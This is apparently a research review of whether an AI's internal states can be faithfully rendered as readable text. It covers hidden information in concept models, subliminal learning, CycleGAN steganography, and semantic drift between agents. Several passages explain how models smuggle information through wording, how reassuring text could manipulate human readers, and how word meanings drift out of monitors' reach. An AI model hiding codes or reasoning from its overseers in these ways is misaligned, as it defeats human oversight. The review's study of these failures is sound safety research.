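*Universality and Hidden Information in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Cunningham, 2023) reports experiments on CUB that used 109 concepts and Inception-v3, an image network pretrained on ImageNet. Cunningham kept each photograph's own labels. Most researchers give every photograph of a species the same labels, which allows a network to recognise the species first and then look up its concepts.

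In sequential training, the front half of the model learns to score the concepts, then stays fixed while the back half learns to name species from those scores. In joint training, errors in naming species also change the front half. Sequential models named about 40% of species correctly and joint models about 70%. When human labels replaced the scores, accuracy fell to about 30% for the sequential models and about 15% for the joint models. Joint training had therefore raised accuracy by making the scores less like the concepts they were named after.

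He had expected two joint models to encode the additional information in their scores in unrelated ways. To check, he fed one model's scores into the back half of another and recorded the resulting accuracy, which he called cross accuracy. Cross accuracy closely followed the models' ordinary accuracy throughout training, and the loss and accuracy curves barely changed even when he began swapping the two models' scores half of the time. The models had therefore learned much the same code at about the same speed.

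The similarity persisted through some changes to the training. When Cunningham added dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, to one of the two models, cross accuracy fell but stayed far above what a sequential model achieved. Changing the weight on the concept loss had a larger effect, and cross accuracy declined fairly smoothly as the two models' settings for this weight moved apart. The additional information also tended to go into concepts with low entropy. A concept that is true of 2% of birds has an entropy of 0.14 bits, compared with 1 bit for a concept that is true of half of them, so its score has more room for other information.

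A back half trained only on sequential scores did better with the joint models' scores than with sequential ones. It can't have learned a new code from scores it never trained on, so some of the additional information must have been expressed through the concepts as the back half already interpreted them. For instance, a joint model might raise the score for "spotted wing" whenever it recognises a species that usually has one, even if the wing is out of view. Freezing the network that takes the scores as input would not prevent this.

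Cunningham then trained back halves on scores from pairs of models. Their ordinary accuracy was no lower than that of single models, but they responded no better to human labels. A small network could identify which of two models had produced a set of scores with 82% to 98% accuracy (guessing would give 50%), so a back half could learn a separate code for each source. Models can evidently share enough of a code for one model's back half to use another's scores, even though those scores still carry recognisable traces of their source.

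For the note-taking agents, these results suggest that p₂ may be high for coded phrases as well as honest ones. If agent 2 gave "the lamp is humming" a probability of 0.3 instead of 0.001, the phrase's penalty would be 1.9 instead of 7.6, hardly more than the penalty for "the cup is full". Two networks can also agree on a meaning that differs from the human one. Saralajew and colleagues found that, when all photographs of a species shared the same labels, a model's scores for wings, bodies and tails came mostly from the bird's head, which is a good clue to the species. A second network trained on the same labels could learn the same shortcut, and a comparison would count it as shared meaning.

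But the networks in the main experiments were only partly separate, because they all started from the same ImageNet weights and only their last layers were new. When Cunningham trained two Inception-v3 networks from scratch, they did not share hidden information in the same way. He was cautious about this result because those networks were much less accurate, so their concepts may have been less stable.

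### Hidden signals between language models

Researchers have since studied a similar question in language models, under the name subliminal learning. They train a teacher model to favour a particular animal, have it write lists of numbers, and train a student model on the lists. The student often comes to favour the same animal, even though the lists contain only numbers.

*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that this works only if teacher and student start from the same weights. On this account, the teacher's preference shifts its numbers in a way that depends on its internal structure, so only a student with a similar structure can recover the preference from that shift. That would support Cunningham's original assumption. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also found the effect to be partly specific to each model. Internal directions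 that stood for ten traits improved predictions more reliably on text from the model they came from than on text from other models.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested the requirement directly in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, using small models from two families, Pythia and OLMo. They trained students under many settings and counted how many students gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than any control student did. The first four rows are for Pythia models of one size.

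| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among them, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

All of these shares are well above chance, so shared initial weights are not necessary. They make a large difference in Pythia, although one student with different initial weights and data order still gained 61 points. The difference was smaller in OLMo, with a median of 9.6 points for the same model and 2.5 for models with different initial weights and training data.

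The signal could also be very simple. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that matched only how often the teacher used each number at the start of a list. These lists kept 40% to 92% of the effect within a model in Pythia, and 5% to 36% in OLMo. Cunningham's penalty would be very small for such a code, because a phrase that an agent writes 12% of the time instead of 10% is not improbable in any single note. The code would matter less for a planner than for a student that trains on thousands of lists, since one note could carry very little information this way.

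In these experiments, the student was not trained to send anything back, and the teacher was not rewarded for conveying its preference. But the task does reward T and R for a useful code, so codes that begin as faint similarities could grow stronger. The evidence favours agents with different initial weights and different training data. Using different training data is hard to combine with the other half of Cunningham's plan, in which the agents need a lot of shared human material to learn the same English.

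### Remedies within a single network

Research on concept models has mostly tried to reduce hidden information without a second network. In *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) penalise the information that the concept layer keeps about the image while preserving what it reveals about the answer. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) adds a loss that targets leakage directly, but its full method lowered task leakage by only 30%, from 0.208 to 0.145.

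Some researchers doubt that all hidden information should be removed. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) argues that leakage can be harmless, and even useful when the list of concepts is incomplete, as long as people can still correct the model. One common design stores the extra information in unnamed numbers alongside the concept scores, much like Cunningham's free bits.

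*Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) shows that correcting such a model's concepts can still make its predictions worse. Suppose the network wrongly scores a beak as hooked, and the unnamed numbers have learned to compensate. If a person corrects the beak score, the compensation remains, and the model may now predict the wrong species. An earlier remedy trains the model to do well once someone has corrected every concept, but with a hundred concepts people will usually correct only a few.

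The new loss penalises any step in a series of corrections that makes the prediction worse. If the task loss goes from 0.9 to 1.2 after one correction and reaches 0.4 when all the concepts are right, the earlier remedy depends only on the 0.4, while the new one also penalises the rise of 0.3. With both in use, corrections made predictions worse less often and by smaller amounts, and the models stayed about as accurate. The concepts are therefore safer to correct, but the unnamed numbers are as unreadable as before, so people still can't see what else the prediction depends on.

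## A loss for translating internal states into text and back

A stricter requirement is that the whole internal state be preserved when translated into words and back. The unnamed numbers in concept models would not meet it. Paul Bricman based a method called representational tethers on this requirement in *Hypothesis Subspace*, a 2022 series of alignment proposals.

Bricman started from recorded brain activity, which with enough data would be a better record of human thought than writing. But public datasets covered only about 30,000 people for short periods, and nobody can tell what a person is thinking from a brain recording. He considered the version that uses written language by far the most realistic. The proposal included no experiment.

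### What the two losses reward

As before, T turns the latent state z into a text, y, and R turns y into a new state, ẑ. Both train along with the rest of the model. In its simplest form the loss is

L = L_task + λ₁‖z − ẑ‖² − λ₂ log p(y)

where p(y) is the probability that a language model gives the text. The squared distance penalises poor adequacy, and the last term penalises poor fluency.

Each of these terms alone has a useless solution. With only the distance term, T could spell out the state in binary, writing "carpet" for 1 and "cup" for 0. R would recover z as precisely as the length of the text allowed, but nobody else could read the text. With only the fluency term, T could write the same very probable sentence whatever the robot was doing. Bricman's own measure of fluency would penalise this repetition because it compares all the translations with the whole range of human text,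 but T could still write varied, natural prose unrelated to z.

The weights determine how much detail T includes. Suppose "The cup is full" has a −log p(y) of 8 and leaves a squared distance of 0.5, while a sentence that also gives the gap between water and rim has a −log p(y) of 25 and leaves a squared distance of 0.1. If λ₁ is 10, the longer sentence lowers the distance term by 4 and raises the fluency term by 17λ₂, so T will write it only if λ₂ is below about 0.24.

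The model can also lower the distance by changing z. Multiplying every coordinate by 0.1 cuts the squared distance to a hundredth without improving the translation, so designers would have to fix the scale of z. Bricman instead wanted the model to lower the distance by learning to represent the world in terms that text can express.

Bricman's optional step is to overwrite z with ẑ, so that the agent continues from the translated state. This helps because the distance between z and ẑ doesn't measure how much the lost information matters to the task. If a crack in the cup occupies one coordinate in 500, losing it barely changes ‖z − ẑ‖², but the robot may grip too hard and break the cup. With overwriting, that failure raises L_task. Bricman would overwrite either at every step or only occasionally. Occasional overwriting would let the model sometimes use states that text can't express, and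 it closely resembles Cunningham's interruptions without the paraphraser.

Overwriting at every step makes the text a complete record of what passes through z, but information can still reach the planner if the network has a path around that layer. Bricman therefore assumes a bottleneck layer that all information has to pass through.

### Learning through a choice of words

Gradient descent depends on how the loss changes when a parameter changes slightly. A slight change in T usually doesn't change the words it produces, so the loss computed from the text stays the same until a word changes. The gradient for T is therefore zero almost everywhere, and T can't learn from R's errors. R can still be trained by gradient descent, because the text is only its input.

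Reinforcement learning gets around the missing gradient by trial and error. T samples a text, and training makes that text more or less likely depending on the loss that follows. Suppose T chooses between "full", with probability 0.6 and loss 1, and "empty", with probability 0.4 and loss 3. The true gradient of the expected loss with respect to the log-odds of "full" is 0.6 × 0.4 × (1 − 3) = −0.48, so training should make "full" more likely. The estimate from one sample is the loss times the gradient of the chosen word's log-probability, which is 1 × 0.4 = 0.4 for "full" and 3 × (−0.6) = −1.8 for "empty". These estimates average to the correct −0.48, but the 60% of samples that choose "full" push T the wrong way.

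Subtracting the average loss, 1.8, from each loss changes the two estimates to −0.32 and −0.72. Both now have the right sign, and their average is still −0.48. The noise is worse in a fifty-word note because all the words share one score, so it takes many samples to determine which words caused an error. However, T trains on exactly the text that people will read, and the method works even if the text passes through something with no gradient, such as a human judge.

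Continuous approximations give a less noisy signal. In the Gumbel-softmax method, T passes on a weighted blend of word vectors instead of one word. The method adds random noise to each word's score and divides the result by a temperature, τ, before converting the scores to weights. Without the noise, probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 would become weights of 0.55 and 0.45 at τ = 2, and 0.79 and 0.21 at τ = 0.3. As τ approaches zero, nearly all the weight falls on one word.

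The drawback is that R learns from blends that nobody can write down. A blend with 55% "full" could come to mean something different from one with 56%, much as concept scores of 0.93 and 0.97 can identify different birds. These distinctions disappear when T writes real words, so performance may drop. Lowering τ during training reduces the mismatch but makes the gradients more erratic. A straight-through estimator gives R real words from the start, but calculates T's gradient as if the choice of word had changed nothing. Because this is an approximation, some updates may fail to lower the loss.

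### Twenty-four perfect translators

Suppose the robot distinguishes four states: the cup is on the counter, in the gripper, on the table, or in pieces on the floor. T has one sentence for each state. It can match states to sentences in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways, and R can learn to reverse any of them. All 24 translators therefore recover the original state perfectly, but 23 of them mislead the robot's owner by describing some states with the wrong sentence.

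Trainers can fix one pair by showing the robot a cup on the counter and requiring the correct sentence. This leaves 6 translators. Fixing two pairs leaves 2, and fixing three leaves 1, because only one state remains for the last sentence. In general, fixing k pairs among n states leaves (n − k)! translators, so with twenty states, fixing ten pairs still leaves 3,628,800.

Fluency can rule out some wrong translators without pairs if the language model scores a whole rollout. A cup can move between the gripper and either the counter or the table. It can also fall from the gripper and break, after which it stays broken. A translator that swaps "in the gripper" and "in pieces" would produce stories of broken cups reappearing whole on the table, to which a language model should assign low probability. Only two of the 24 translators always produce plausible stories, the correct one and one that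 swaps the counter and the table. A known pair for the counter or the table identifies the correct translator, but a known pair for the broken cup doesn't.

*A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2022) studies this kind of inference, with whale communication as the motivating case. Its method picks the translator whose output is most plausible under a language model. For example, GPT-3 assigned over 1,000 times more probability to a calf nursing from its mother than to one nursing from its father. Context also helps. An opening paragraph about returning from a reef and one about returning from an ocean basin were about equally probable on their own, but when the next paragraph mentioned turtles "at the reef", the text with the reef opening was about 10,000 times more probable.

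In one of their models, a language describes relations between things, such as which animals eat which. The bound on the translation error has one part that shrinks as the amount of source text grows and another, proportional to log n/(α²d), that does not. Here n is the number of things, d is the average number of relations per thing, and α measures how far the two languages' facts agree. If everything about the counter and the table is symmetrical, more recordings of the robot won't help tell them apart, but a richer world has fewer such symmetries.

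That partly supports Bricman, who raised the problem of the arbitrary translator but wasn't sure how serious it was. In his example, T and R swap "red" and "blue", so when the robot sees a red flower, the text describes a blue one. The round trip is perfect and most sentences stay natural, but red flowers suggest romance more than blue ones do, so the swap makes the text somewhat less fluent. He thought that finding a key that produced fluent text in every new context would almost amount to matching the two sets of concepts, and he asked for a counterexample.

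In the kitchen, a flexible translator could swap red and blue for mugs only, since a blue mug is as ordinary as a red one but a spill of blue wine would look odd. Swapping left and right would be more dangerous. Nearly every sentence about passing a chair would still sound natural, and the owner might step into the robot's path.

The theory offers little protection against such selective swaps, because its error bound is useful only when the set of possible translators is small. In a second model, the bound is roughly ln|Θ|/(αN), where |Θ| is the number of possible translators, N is the number of source texts, and α is now the share of texts that are nonsense in both languages. With 100,000 texts, an α of 0.5 and a network with a million 8-bit weights, the bound is about 110, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 1. The theory also assumes a fixed source language, but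 in Bricman's method the states keep changing during training.

Bricman's fallback was a limited set of matched examples, which machine translation often uses to anchor back-translation. *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication* (2025) explains that back-translation training improves the two directions of translation alternately. For the robot, captions like Cunningham's would serve as the matched examples.

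### Round trips through pictures

Computer vision researchers have tried similar loops since 2017. *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks* (Zhu, Park and colleagues, 2017) introduced CycleGAN, which learns to translate between two collections of images without matched pairs. In one task, the collections were street photographs and label maps that colour each pixel by the kind of object it shows. A round-trip loss compares each image with its reconstruction, and a network that learns to distinguish translations from real images serves the same purpose as the fluency score.

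With the round-trip loss alone, CycleGAN labelled 10% of pixels correctly. With the realism loss alone it reached 53%, even though it produced the same label map for every photograph. Pixel accuracy is evidently a lenient measure on street scenes, because they look much alike. With both losses it reached 58%, compared with 85% for a system that learned from matched pairs.

CycleGAN sometimes swapped the labels for trees and buildings, a mistake like Bricman's colour swap, and Zhu and colleagues thought that fixing it might require some human labelling. *Learning image-to-image translation using paired and unpaired training samples* (2018) reports the same confusion and offers a method that can use a small set of matched pairs to counter it. *Extremely Weak Supervised Image-to-Image Translation for Semantic Segmentation* (Shukla, Van Gool and Timofte, 2019) needed only one selected pair to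 do much better than CycleGAN and about as well as a system trained on thousands. One street scene can show trees, buildings and cars together, so a single pair may fix many labels.

A model can also hide a code in its translation. In *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) trained CycleGAN on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. It turned a photograph of a white roof with black dots into a map on which the roof looked plain grey, then rebuilt the photograph with every dot in place, because the map stored the dots in a faint, fine-grained pattern. Adding noise of about three brightness levels out of 256 to the map changed the reconstruction almost as much as any noise could, and ordinary JPEG compression destroyed the pattern.

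Chu and colleagues attribute the code to the fact that a map holds less information than a photograph. One map fits a vast number of photographs, which may differ in roof colour or tree position, but the round-trip loss penalises all but the original. The decoder also adapted to the code. As training went on, smaller and smaller changes to a map were enough to make the decoder produce a chosen photograph. As a possible remedy, they suggest giving the map an extra channel for the surplus information, an idea close to Cunningham's free bits.

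Text can have the same mismatch. If z has 32 coordinates with 16 distinguishable levels each, it holds up to 128 bits, while the plain meaning of a note about the kitchen might convey 30. The distance term penalises T for losing the other 98, even if the planner never uses them, and T can reduce the penalty by encoding them in its choice of words. With overwriting and no distance term, the text would have to carry only the bits necessary for the task. Bricman's design has no paraphraser to disrupt the wording as JPEG compression disrupted the maps.

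*Language Quantized AutoEncoders* (Liu, Yan and Abbeel, 2023) translated images into text and back. An encoder turned each image into 256 vectors and replaced each vector with the nearest token (a word or word fragment) in the vocabulary of RoBERTa, a language model, using a straight-through estimator. The system masked some of these tokens, a frozen RoBERTa filled the gaps, and a decoder rebuilt the image from RoBERTa's output. The encoder and decoder were trained together, with a fluency term weighted at 0.001 in the loss.

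People couldn't read the resulting text; one sample includes "Why Butterfly UK tobacco PE appraisal". Liu and colleagues had expected this, because training only required similar images to get similar text, and the text for a dog might well be about rivers. Removing the fluency term hardly changed how well the text worked for classifying images. Raising the term's weight to 1 helped one kind of classifier and hurt another, but they didn't measure whether it made the text more readable.

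Even so, GPT-3.5 could use the garbled text. Given instructions and five examples of each of two classes, it correctly named the class of a new image 69.8% of the time, while random guessing would give 50%. A language model's success with a translation is therefore weak evidence that people can understand it.

Wei, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *De-Diffusion Makes Text a Strong Cross-Modal Interface*, got much more readable text by using a decoder already trained to turn captions into images. Their encoder wrote 75 tokens, and a frozen text-to-image model rebuilt the picture from them. They used Gumbel-softmax, which produces blends of words during training, and lowered the temperature from 2.0 to 0.3, which they found was enough to close the gap between these blends and real words. They trained the encoder without captions or a fluency term in the loss.

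Wei and colleagues call the output a "scrambled caption". For a picture of a sleeping dog, it includes "white creamy labrador retriever lying lying resting". They gave these captions to Stable Diffusion, an image generator that wasn't used in training. The resulting images had an FID, a statistical distance from the real images, of 6.43, compared with 8.08 for images generated from human captions. FID compares whole collections, so it doesn't show that each picture matched its original. But a language model given 32 worked examples also answered more questions about the original images correctly when it read the scrambled captions (66.2%) than when it read human ones (63.6%).

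Both systems used English vocabulary and contained a frozen network, but the frozen networks had learned different things. RoBERTa had learned which words go together, which could help make the text fluent but didn't limit the visual meaning the trainable decoder could assign to each word. The text-to-image model had learned the visual meanings of words from captioned pictures, so the encoder had to use words with those meanings. In terms of the 24 translators, the model's weights contained a huge number of known pairs. The encoder's pretrained image network, which had also learned partly from captioned images, helped too. When Wei and colleagues trained that network from scratch, accuracy on a five-way classification test fell from 97.0% to 72.2%, even with longer training.

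A frozen decoder doesn't guarantee that every word in the text is true. The text for one photograph of a train contains "pretoria namibia railway platform", although Pretoria is in South Africa. Perhaps the place names helped the decoder produce the right light or style of carriage, but a reader would take them as claims about the location. The encoder can also adapt to a particular decoder. Increasing the trainable part from five layers to nine made the text work less well with Stable Diffusion and lowered classification accuracy to 93.1%, which the researchers attributed to overfitting.

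A new robot has no ready-made decoder from English to its latent states. Designers could have a text-to-image model draw the scene that T describes and then pass the image through the robot's own encoder, but this would capture only what a picture can show. Natural language autoencoders translate the internal activations of language models into text and back.

### Fluent text that people still can't use

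Bricman expected fluency to be the weaker of the two measures, because a distance is easy to calculate but naturalness is hard to test well. A capable model might find text that scores well but that no person would write. For example, language models tend to give a phrase a higher probability after it has appeared several times, so T could repeat "the cup is full" with little penalty and encode information in the number of repetitions. He suggested that the model in training might help to judge fluency, so that the judge would improve along with the writer. However, both could then move away from human language unless the judging stayed tied to fixed human text.

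Even accurate text may be too long for a person to read. Bricman imagined one second of the model's processing taking an hour to read. If the robot compares 200 plans of five steps each and describes each step in 50 words, it produces 50,000 words for one decision, which takes about three and a half hours to read at 240 words a minute. The owner could read only the chosen plan in about a minute, but wouldn't learn what the robot rejected. Bricman proposed penalizing length and using automated systems to search the text for problems.

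Short text can instead be too dense for its reader, whom he compared to a sixteenth-century scribe with a modern biochemistry textbook. Restricting T to everyday vocabulary would help, but with overwriting it would also restrict the agent to thoughts that everyday vocabulary can express. He acknowledged that competitors might drop the constraint to get results like move 37, the move in AlphaGo's 2016 match against Lee Sedol that experts at first took for a mistake.

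The task may also outweigh fluency during training, and Bricman had no general rule for balancing them. He raised the possibility of having people read the translated thoughts before the model could carry out its plan, and rewarding the model for their approval. That would encourage the model to write reassuring text. Bricman conceded that it could probably manipulate its readers, but he thought its intention to do so would also have to pass through the bottleneck, where an automated monitor might detect it. The monitor can detect it only if the words have kept their ordinary meanings.

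## Messages between agents, and why their meaning drifts

To check that an agent's words have kept their ordinary meanings, we first need a test for whether a vector and a sentence mean the same thing. *Translating Neuralese* (Andreas, Dragan and Klein, 2017) proposes one for agents that send each other vectors. In one of the paper's games, two cars have to reach their goals on a small map without colliding. Neither car can see the other, but at each step they send each other a vector of 64 numbers. The cars learn what to put in these vectors by playing, and the researchers call the resulting language neuralese.

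Nobody speaks both neuralese and English, so there are no matched sentences from which to learn a translation. But people can play the same game as the agents, and Andreas and colleagues recorded nearly 400 games in which pairs of people sent each other messages of one to three words. They count a vector and a phrase as translations of each other if both give a listener the same belief about the sender's situation.

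### Equal beliefs as equal meanings

Let x be the sender's situation and c what the listener already knows. After a message z, Bayes' rule gives the listener's belief:

β(x | z, c) = p(z | x) p(x | c) / Σ p(z | x′) p(x′ | c)

The sum runs over all possible situations x′. One network estimates p(z | x) for vectors from the agents' games, and another estimates it for English phrases from the human games. The quality of a translation from z to z′ is the expected KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another:

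q(z, z′) = E[ Σ β(x | z, c) ln ( β(x | z, c) / β(x | z′, c) ) ]

The expectation gives most weight to situations where both messages are likely. If q is zero, the two messages always produce the same belief. The translation of a vector is the phrase with the lowest q.

Suppose the cup robot sends a vector to a second robot that is blocking its path, and the cup is equally likely to be full or empty.

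| Message | Probability if full | Probability if empty | Listener's belief that the cup is full | KL divergence from the vector's belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The vector | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| "It's full" | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.037 |
| "Coming through" | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.368 |

For "It's full", the divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2), or about 0.037, so this is the better translation. Conventional machine translation would choose the phrase that people use most often in the situations where the vector occurs. In those situations, "It's full" has a probability of 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.37, and "Coming through" has a probability of 0.5. The conventional method would therefore choose "Coming through", a common phrase that gives the listener no information about the cup.

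The belief criterion also limits how much reward can be lost in translation. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the listener takes the best action given its belief, and q is at most D, then translating the message lowers the expected reward by at most √(2D). By Pinsker's inequality, the two beliefs differ by at most √(D/2) on average, so the listener can misjudge the value of any action by about that much. The error can count twice, because the listener may underrate the best action and overrate the one it takes.

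For "It's full", the loss is at most 0.27. The actual loss may be zero, since a robot that is 80% sure of a full cup will probably make way just as it would at 90%. The guarantee is useful only for very close translations, because guaranteeing a loss below 0.05 requires q to be below 0.00125. It also applies to a simplified game with one message and one action.

Andreas and colleagues considered judging translations by the listener's actions, but chose the listener's beliefs because they wanted people to understand the agents as well as cooperate with them. They used an example to show how judging by actions can go wrong. One language has a name for each of three shapes, while another has only "few" and "many", for the number of sides. The listener has to pull a lever that depends on the shape's size. In this game, only "few" makes the listener pull the correct lever for a hexagon, so a translator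 designed only for success would translate "hexagon" as "few", even though that misdescribes the shape.

*Translating Neuralese* tested the translations with a simulated listener, which saw two situations and had to pick the one the message came from. In a game about colours, the listener was right 86% of the time with the belief criterion and 72% with the conventional one. It was right only 83% of the time with messages written by people, which suggests that the agents had found a better way to describe colours and that the translation preserved it. For photographs of birds, the figures were 75% and 57%. The driving game was harder, with figures of 57% and 45%, where guessing would give 50%. The simulated listener agreed with real people on only 77% to 83% of judgments, so these figures only approximate what people would understand.

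This translator is a readout whose words get their meaning from the situations in which people used them. That rules out most of the arbitrary translators that a round-trip loss allows. But it can only return phrases from a list that people have already used, so if a vector encodes something no player ever mentioned, the translator still returns the nearest phrase on the list.

### "Punk" for "child"

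Designers could avoid the need for a dictionary by having the agents exchange English from the start, but further training can change what the English means. Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, measured this with two translation programs. The first translated French into English, and the second translated that English into German. Both had learned from human translations of talks. The researchers then trained them together on captions of photographs and rewarded the first program only for how well the second produced the correct German. The reward did not score the intermediate English, but the researchers could check it because the captions also existed in English.

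On BLEU, which scores from 0 to 100 how closely a translation matches a human one, the German rose from 16.3 to 24.5, while the English fell from 27.2 to 12.4. For an old man in a black jacket, the first program wrote "a old teaching black watching on the table", with "table" repeated several more times, and the second still produced German about an older man in black. In one trained pair, "punk" replaced the English word for a child in 15 of 35 captions. No training data connected the two words, so this use must have arisen between the programs. This private language could survive paraphrasing, like the one Cunningham worried about.

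Lee and colleagues achieved about three quarters of the improvement in German without any drift, reaching a score of 22.4 when they froze the first program and trained only the second.

*Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020) repeated the game but trained the programs with a straight-through estimator instead of reinforcement learning. The German score rose by 11.3 points and the English score fell by 10.2, so the drift doesn't depend on the noise of trial and error. Freezing the first program held back the German score more than in the earlier game, limiting its gain to 5.3 points. Limiting the length of the English messages slowed the drift but did not stop it.

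Drift is harder to see when the sentences stay intact than when they turn into "table table table". *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift* (Jacob, Lewis and Andreas, 2021) used a strategy game in which one network, the instructor, chooses a command and another, the executor, moves the army. The instructor could only choose among 500 commands that people had written, so the grammar could not change. Both networks first imitated human players and then trained together to win.

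For some commands, the executor began building a different unit from the one named. The meaning of "swordman" shifted most, probably because spearmen are slightly stronger in this game. An executor that misread "swordman" as "spearman" would win a little more often, and training would reinforce the mistake. The cup robot's use of "steady" could drift in the same way.

### Why success alone does not fix a meaning

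Jacob and colleagues also analysed drift in a game small enough to solve exactly. The instructor sees a triangle or a square and sends either "push red" or "push blue". The executor then pushes a button, and both get a reward if it is red for the triangle or blue for the square. Let i be the probability that the instructor names the correct button, and e the probability that the executor pushes the button named. They succeed if both do their part or if both get it wrong, so the expected reward is

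J = i·e + (1 − i)(1 − e)

The reward is 1 when i and e are both 1 or both 0. When both are 0, "push red" reliably means "push blue".

Training changes e in proportion to i − ½, and i in proportion to e − ½. Suppose the executor starts with a fair grasp of English (e = 0.7), but the instructor is usually wrong (i = 0.2). The executor succeeds more often by disobeying, so e falls. The instructor improves because the executor usually obeys, but too slowly. When e reaches 0.5, i is only about 0.28, and both then fall to zero. Jacob and colleagues proved that this happens whenever i + e starts below 1, so an executor that initially understands the words can lose their meaning because of a bad partner.

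The proposed remedy is to give the executor a second task with its own instructor. In the second task the correct buttons are reversed, blue for the triangle and red for the square. Both instructors start with the same habits, so if the first names the correct button 20% of the time, the second does so 80% of the time, and their initial effects on the executor cancel out. Both instructors learn from an executor that obeys 70% of the time, and as they learn to name the correct button, obeying becomes more rewarding. With both tasks, no executor that starts with e above ½ ends up with reversed meanings. The proof covers only networks that have a single adjustable number each and already treat the two messages as opposites.

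The researchers made extra versions of the strategy game by changing which units were strong against which. Each version had its own instructor, but all versions shared one executor. They measured drift by adding up, across unit types, the probability that the executor built something other than the unit it was told to build. The total was 2.98 after training on one version and 1.98 after training on three. The meanings were more stable with three versions but still far from fixed, although some of these errors may date from the initial imitation.

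A more practical test paired each executor with an instructor trained only to imitate people. With equal training on each version of the game, the executor trained on one version won 48% of games with this partner, and the one trained on three versions won 61%. Training on more versions usually improved play with the original partner too, but in one version it lowered the win rate from 82% to 79%.

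For the cup robot, this suggests training the same T and R on many household jobs. A robot that only carries cups can use "steady" for whatever speed earns the most reward. If it must also rely on that word when carrying a sleeping cat or a stack of plates, a new meaning that helps with one job is likely to cause failures in another.

### Keeping the words attached to something

Lee and colleagues added two terms to the first translator's reward. One was the probability that a language model gave to its English, and the other measured how well the English identified the photograph that the caption described:

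R = log p(German | English) + β₁ log p(English) + β₂ log p(image | English)

These resemble Bricman's fluency and adequacy, except that the photograph replaces the internal state. Without the image term, "democracy is a political system" would be as acceptable a message as "two elephants and one lion".

| Reward | English score | German score |
|---|---|---|
| Before training together | 27.2 | 16.3 |
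| German only | 12.4 | 24.5 |
| German and image | 14.2 | 26.2 |
| German and language model | 21.6 | 26.9 |
| German, language model and image | 23.7 | 27.9 |

The language model in this table was trained on Wikipedia. With one trained on image captions, the English score reached 26.2, almost its starting value. Without the image term, the language model gave the English a slightly higher probability, but the English was further from the correct translation and contained far too many quotation marks. Lee and colleagues found no replacements like "punk" when they used both terms.

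The German also improved with each constraint, so drift was not necessary to do well on this task. The researchers suggest that the constraints helped by reducing the number of possible languages to search. Photographs suit this purpose because they show what captions describe. They don't show the robot's intentions or the water pressure in a pipe, so a designer would need some other record of what words for those things refer to.

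Seeded iterated learning, the method that Lu and colleagues proposed, doesn't need such a record. It begins with a student that has learned a human language, and repeats a cycle:

1. Copy the student to make a teacher, and train the teacher on the task for a limited time.
2. Have the teacher write messages for many examples.
3. Train the student to imitate these messages, but only briefly.
4. Train the receiver to use the student's messages, then start again.

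The idea comes from research on how languages change as each generation learns from the last. A student that gets little practice learns the regular patterns in its teacher's language more easily than the irregular ones, so most of the teacher's new code should disappear at each step. In most cycles, the student's English did score as more natural than the teacher's when rated by a language model. The German score improved by 12.6 points over the whole process, slightly more than with ordinary training, and the English score did not change. The method holds drift back only while it continues, because the English began to deteriorate as soon as the researchers stopped the cycles and returned to ordinary training.

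A simpler alternative is to keep mixing human examples into the training. Lu and colleagues tried this with three weights on the human examples. The lowest gave nearly the same German score as seeded iterated learning, their own method, but let the English drift. The two higher weights stopped the drift but gave German scores 0.9 and 3.6 points below that method's. A follow-up, *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020), reports that mixed training can collapse in its late stages, whereas seeded iterated learning leaves a model less able to predict real human text. They combined the two methods to reduce both problems.

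An agent that imitates an earlier version of itself can preserve the meanings of its words but can't correct them. Both methods still produced some captions that were grammatical but wrong, and both had trouble with rare words. The trouble with rare words is a safety concern because words such as "tampered" are likely to be rare in an agent's ordinary work.

Thought Cloning removes the pressure from the task reward instead of counteracting it. Hu and Clune (2023), in *Thought Cloning*, trained an agent to imitate what a demonstrator thinks as well as what the demonstrator does. At each step, one part of the agent writes a thought in English, and another part chooses an action after reading the thought and looking at the scene. The loss is roughly

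L = −log p(action | scene, thought) − α log p(thought | scene)

Training therefore compares each word with the one the demonstrator used, whether or not it affects the action, so the agent gains nothing by calling a child a punk. However, the method needs a recorded thought for every step, and the experiments used a simple grid world where a program generated the thoughts. The part that chooses actions also sees the scene directly, so it can learn to ignore a thought, much as a robot with a translation loss can plan from things it never describes. If designers later used rewards to train such an agent to outperform its demonstrators, the meanings of its words could drift too.

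Language models that reason in writing also learn from human text first and then from rewards for correct answers. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) found that OpenAI's o3 model used words such as "disclaim", "vantage" and "illusions" in its reasoning in ways that were hard to interpret. This looks like semantic drift, but odd wording alone doesn't show that the words had acquired stable new meanings. Lee and colleagues could show that "punk" meant child because they had the correct caption for every message, but no such reference exists for a model's private reasoning.

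### Agents that exchange hidden states

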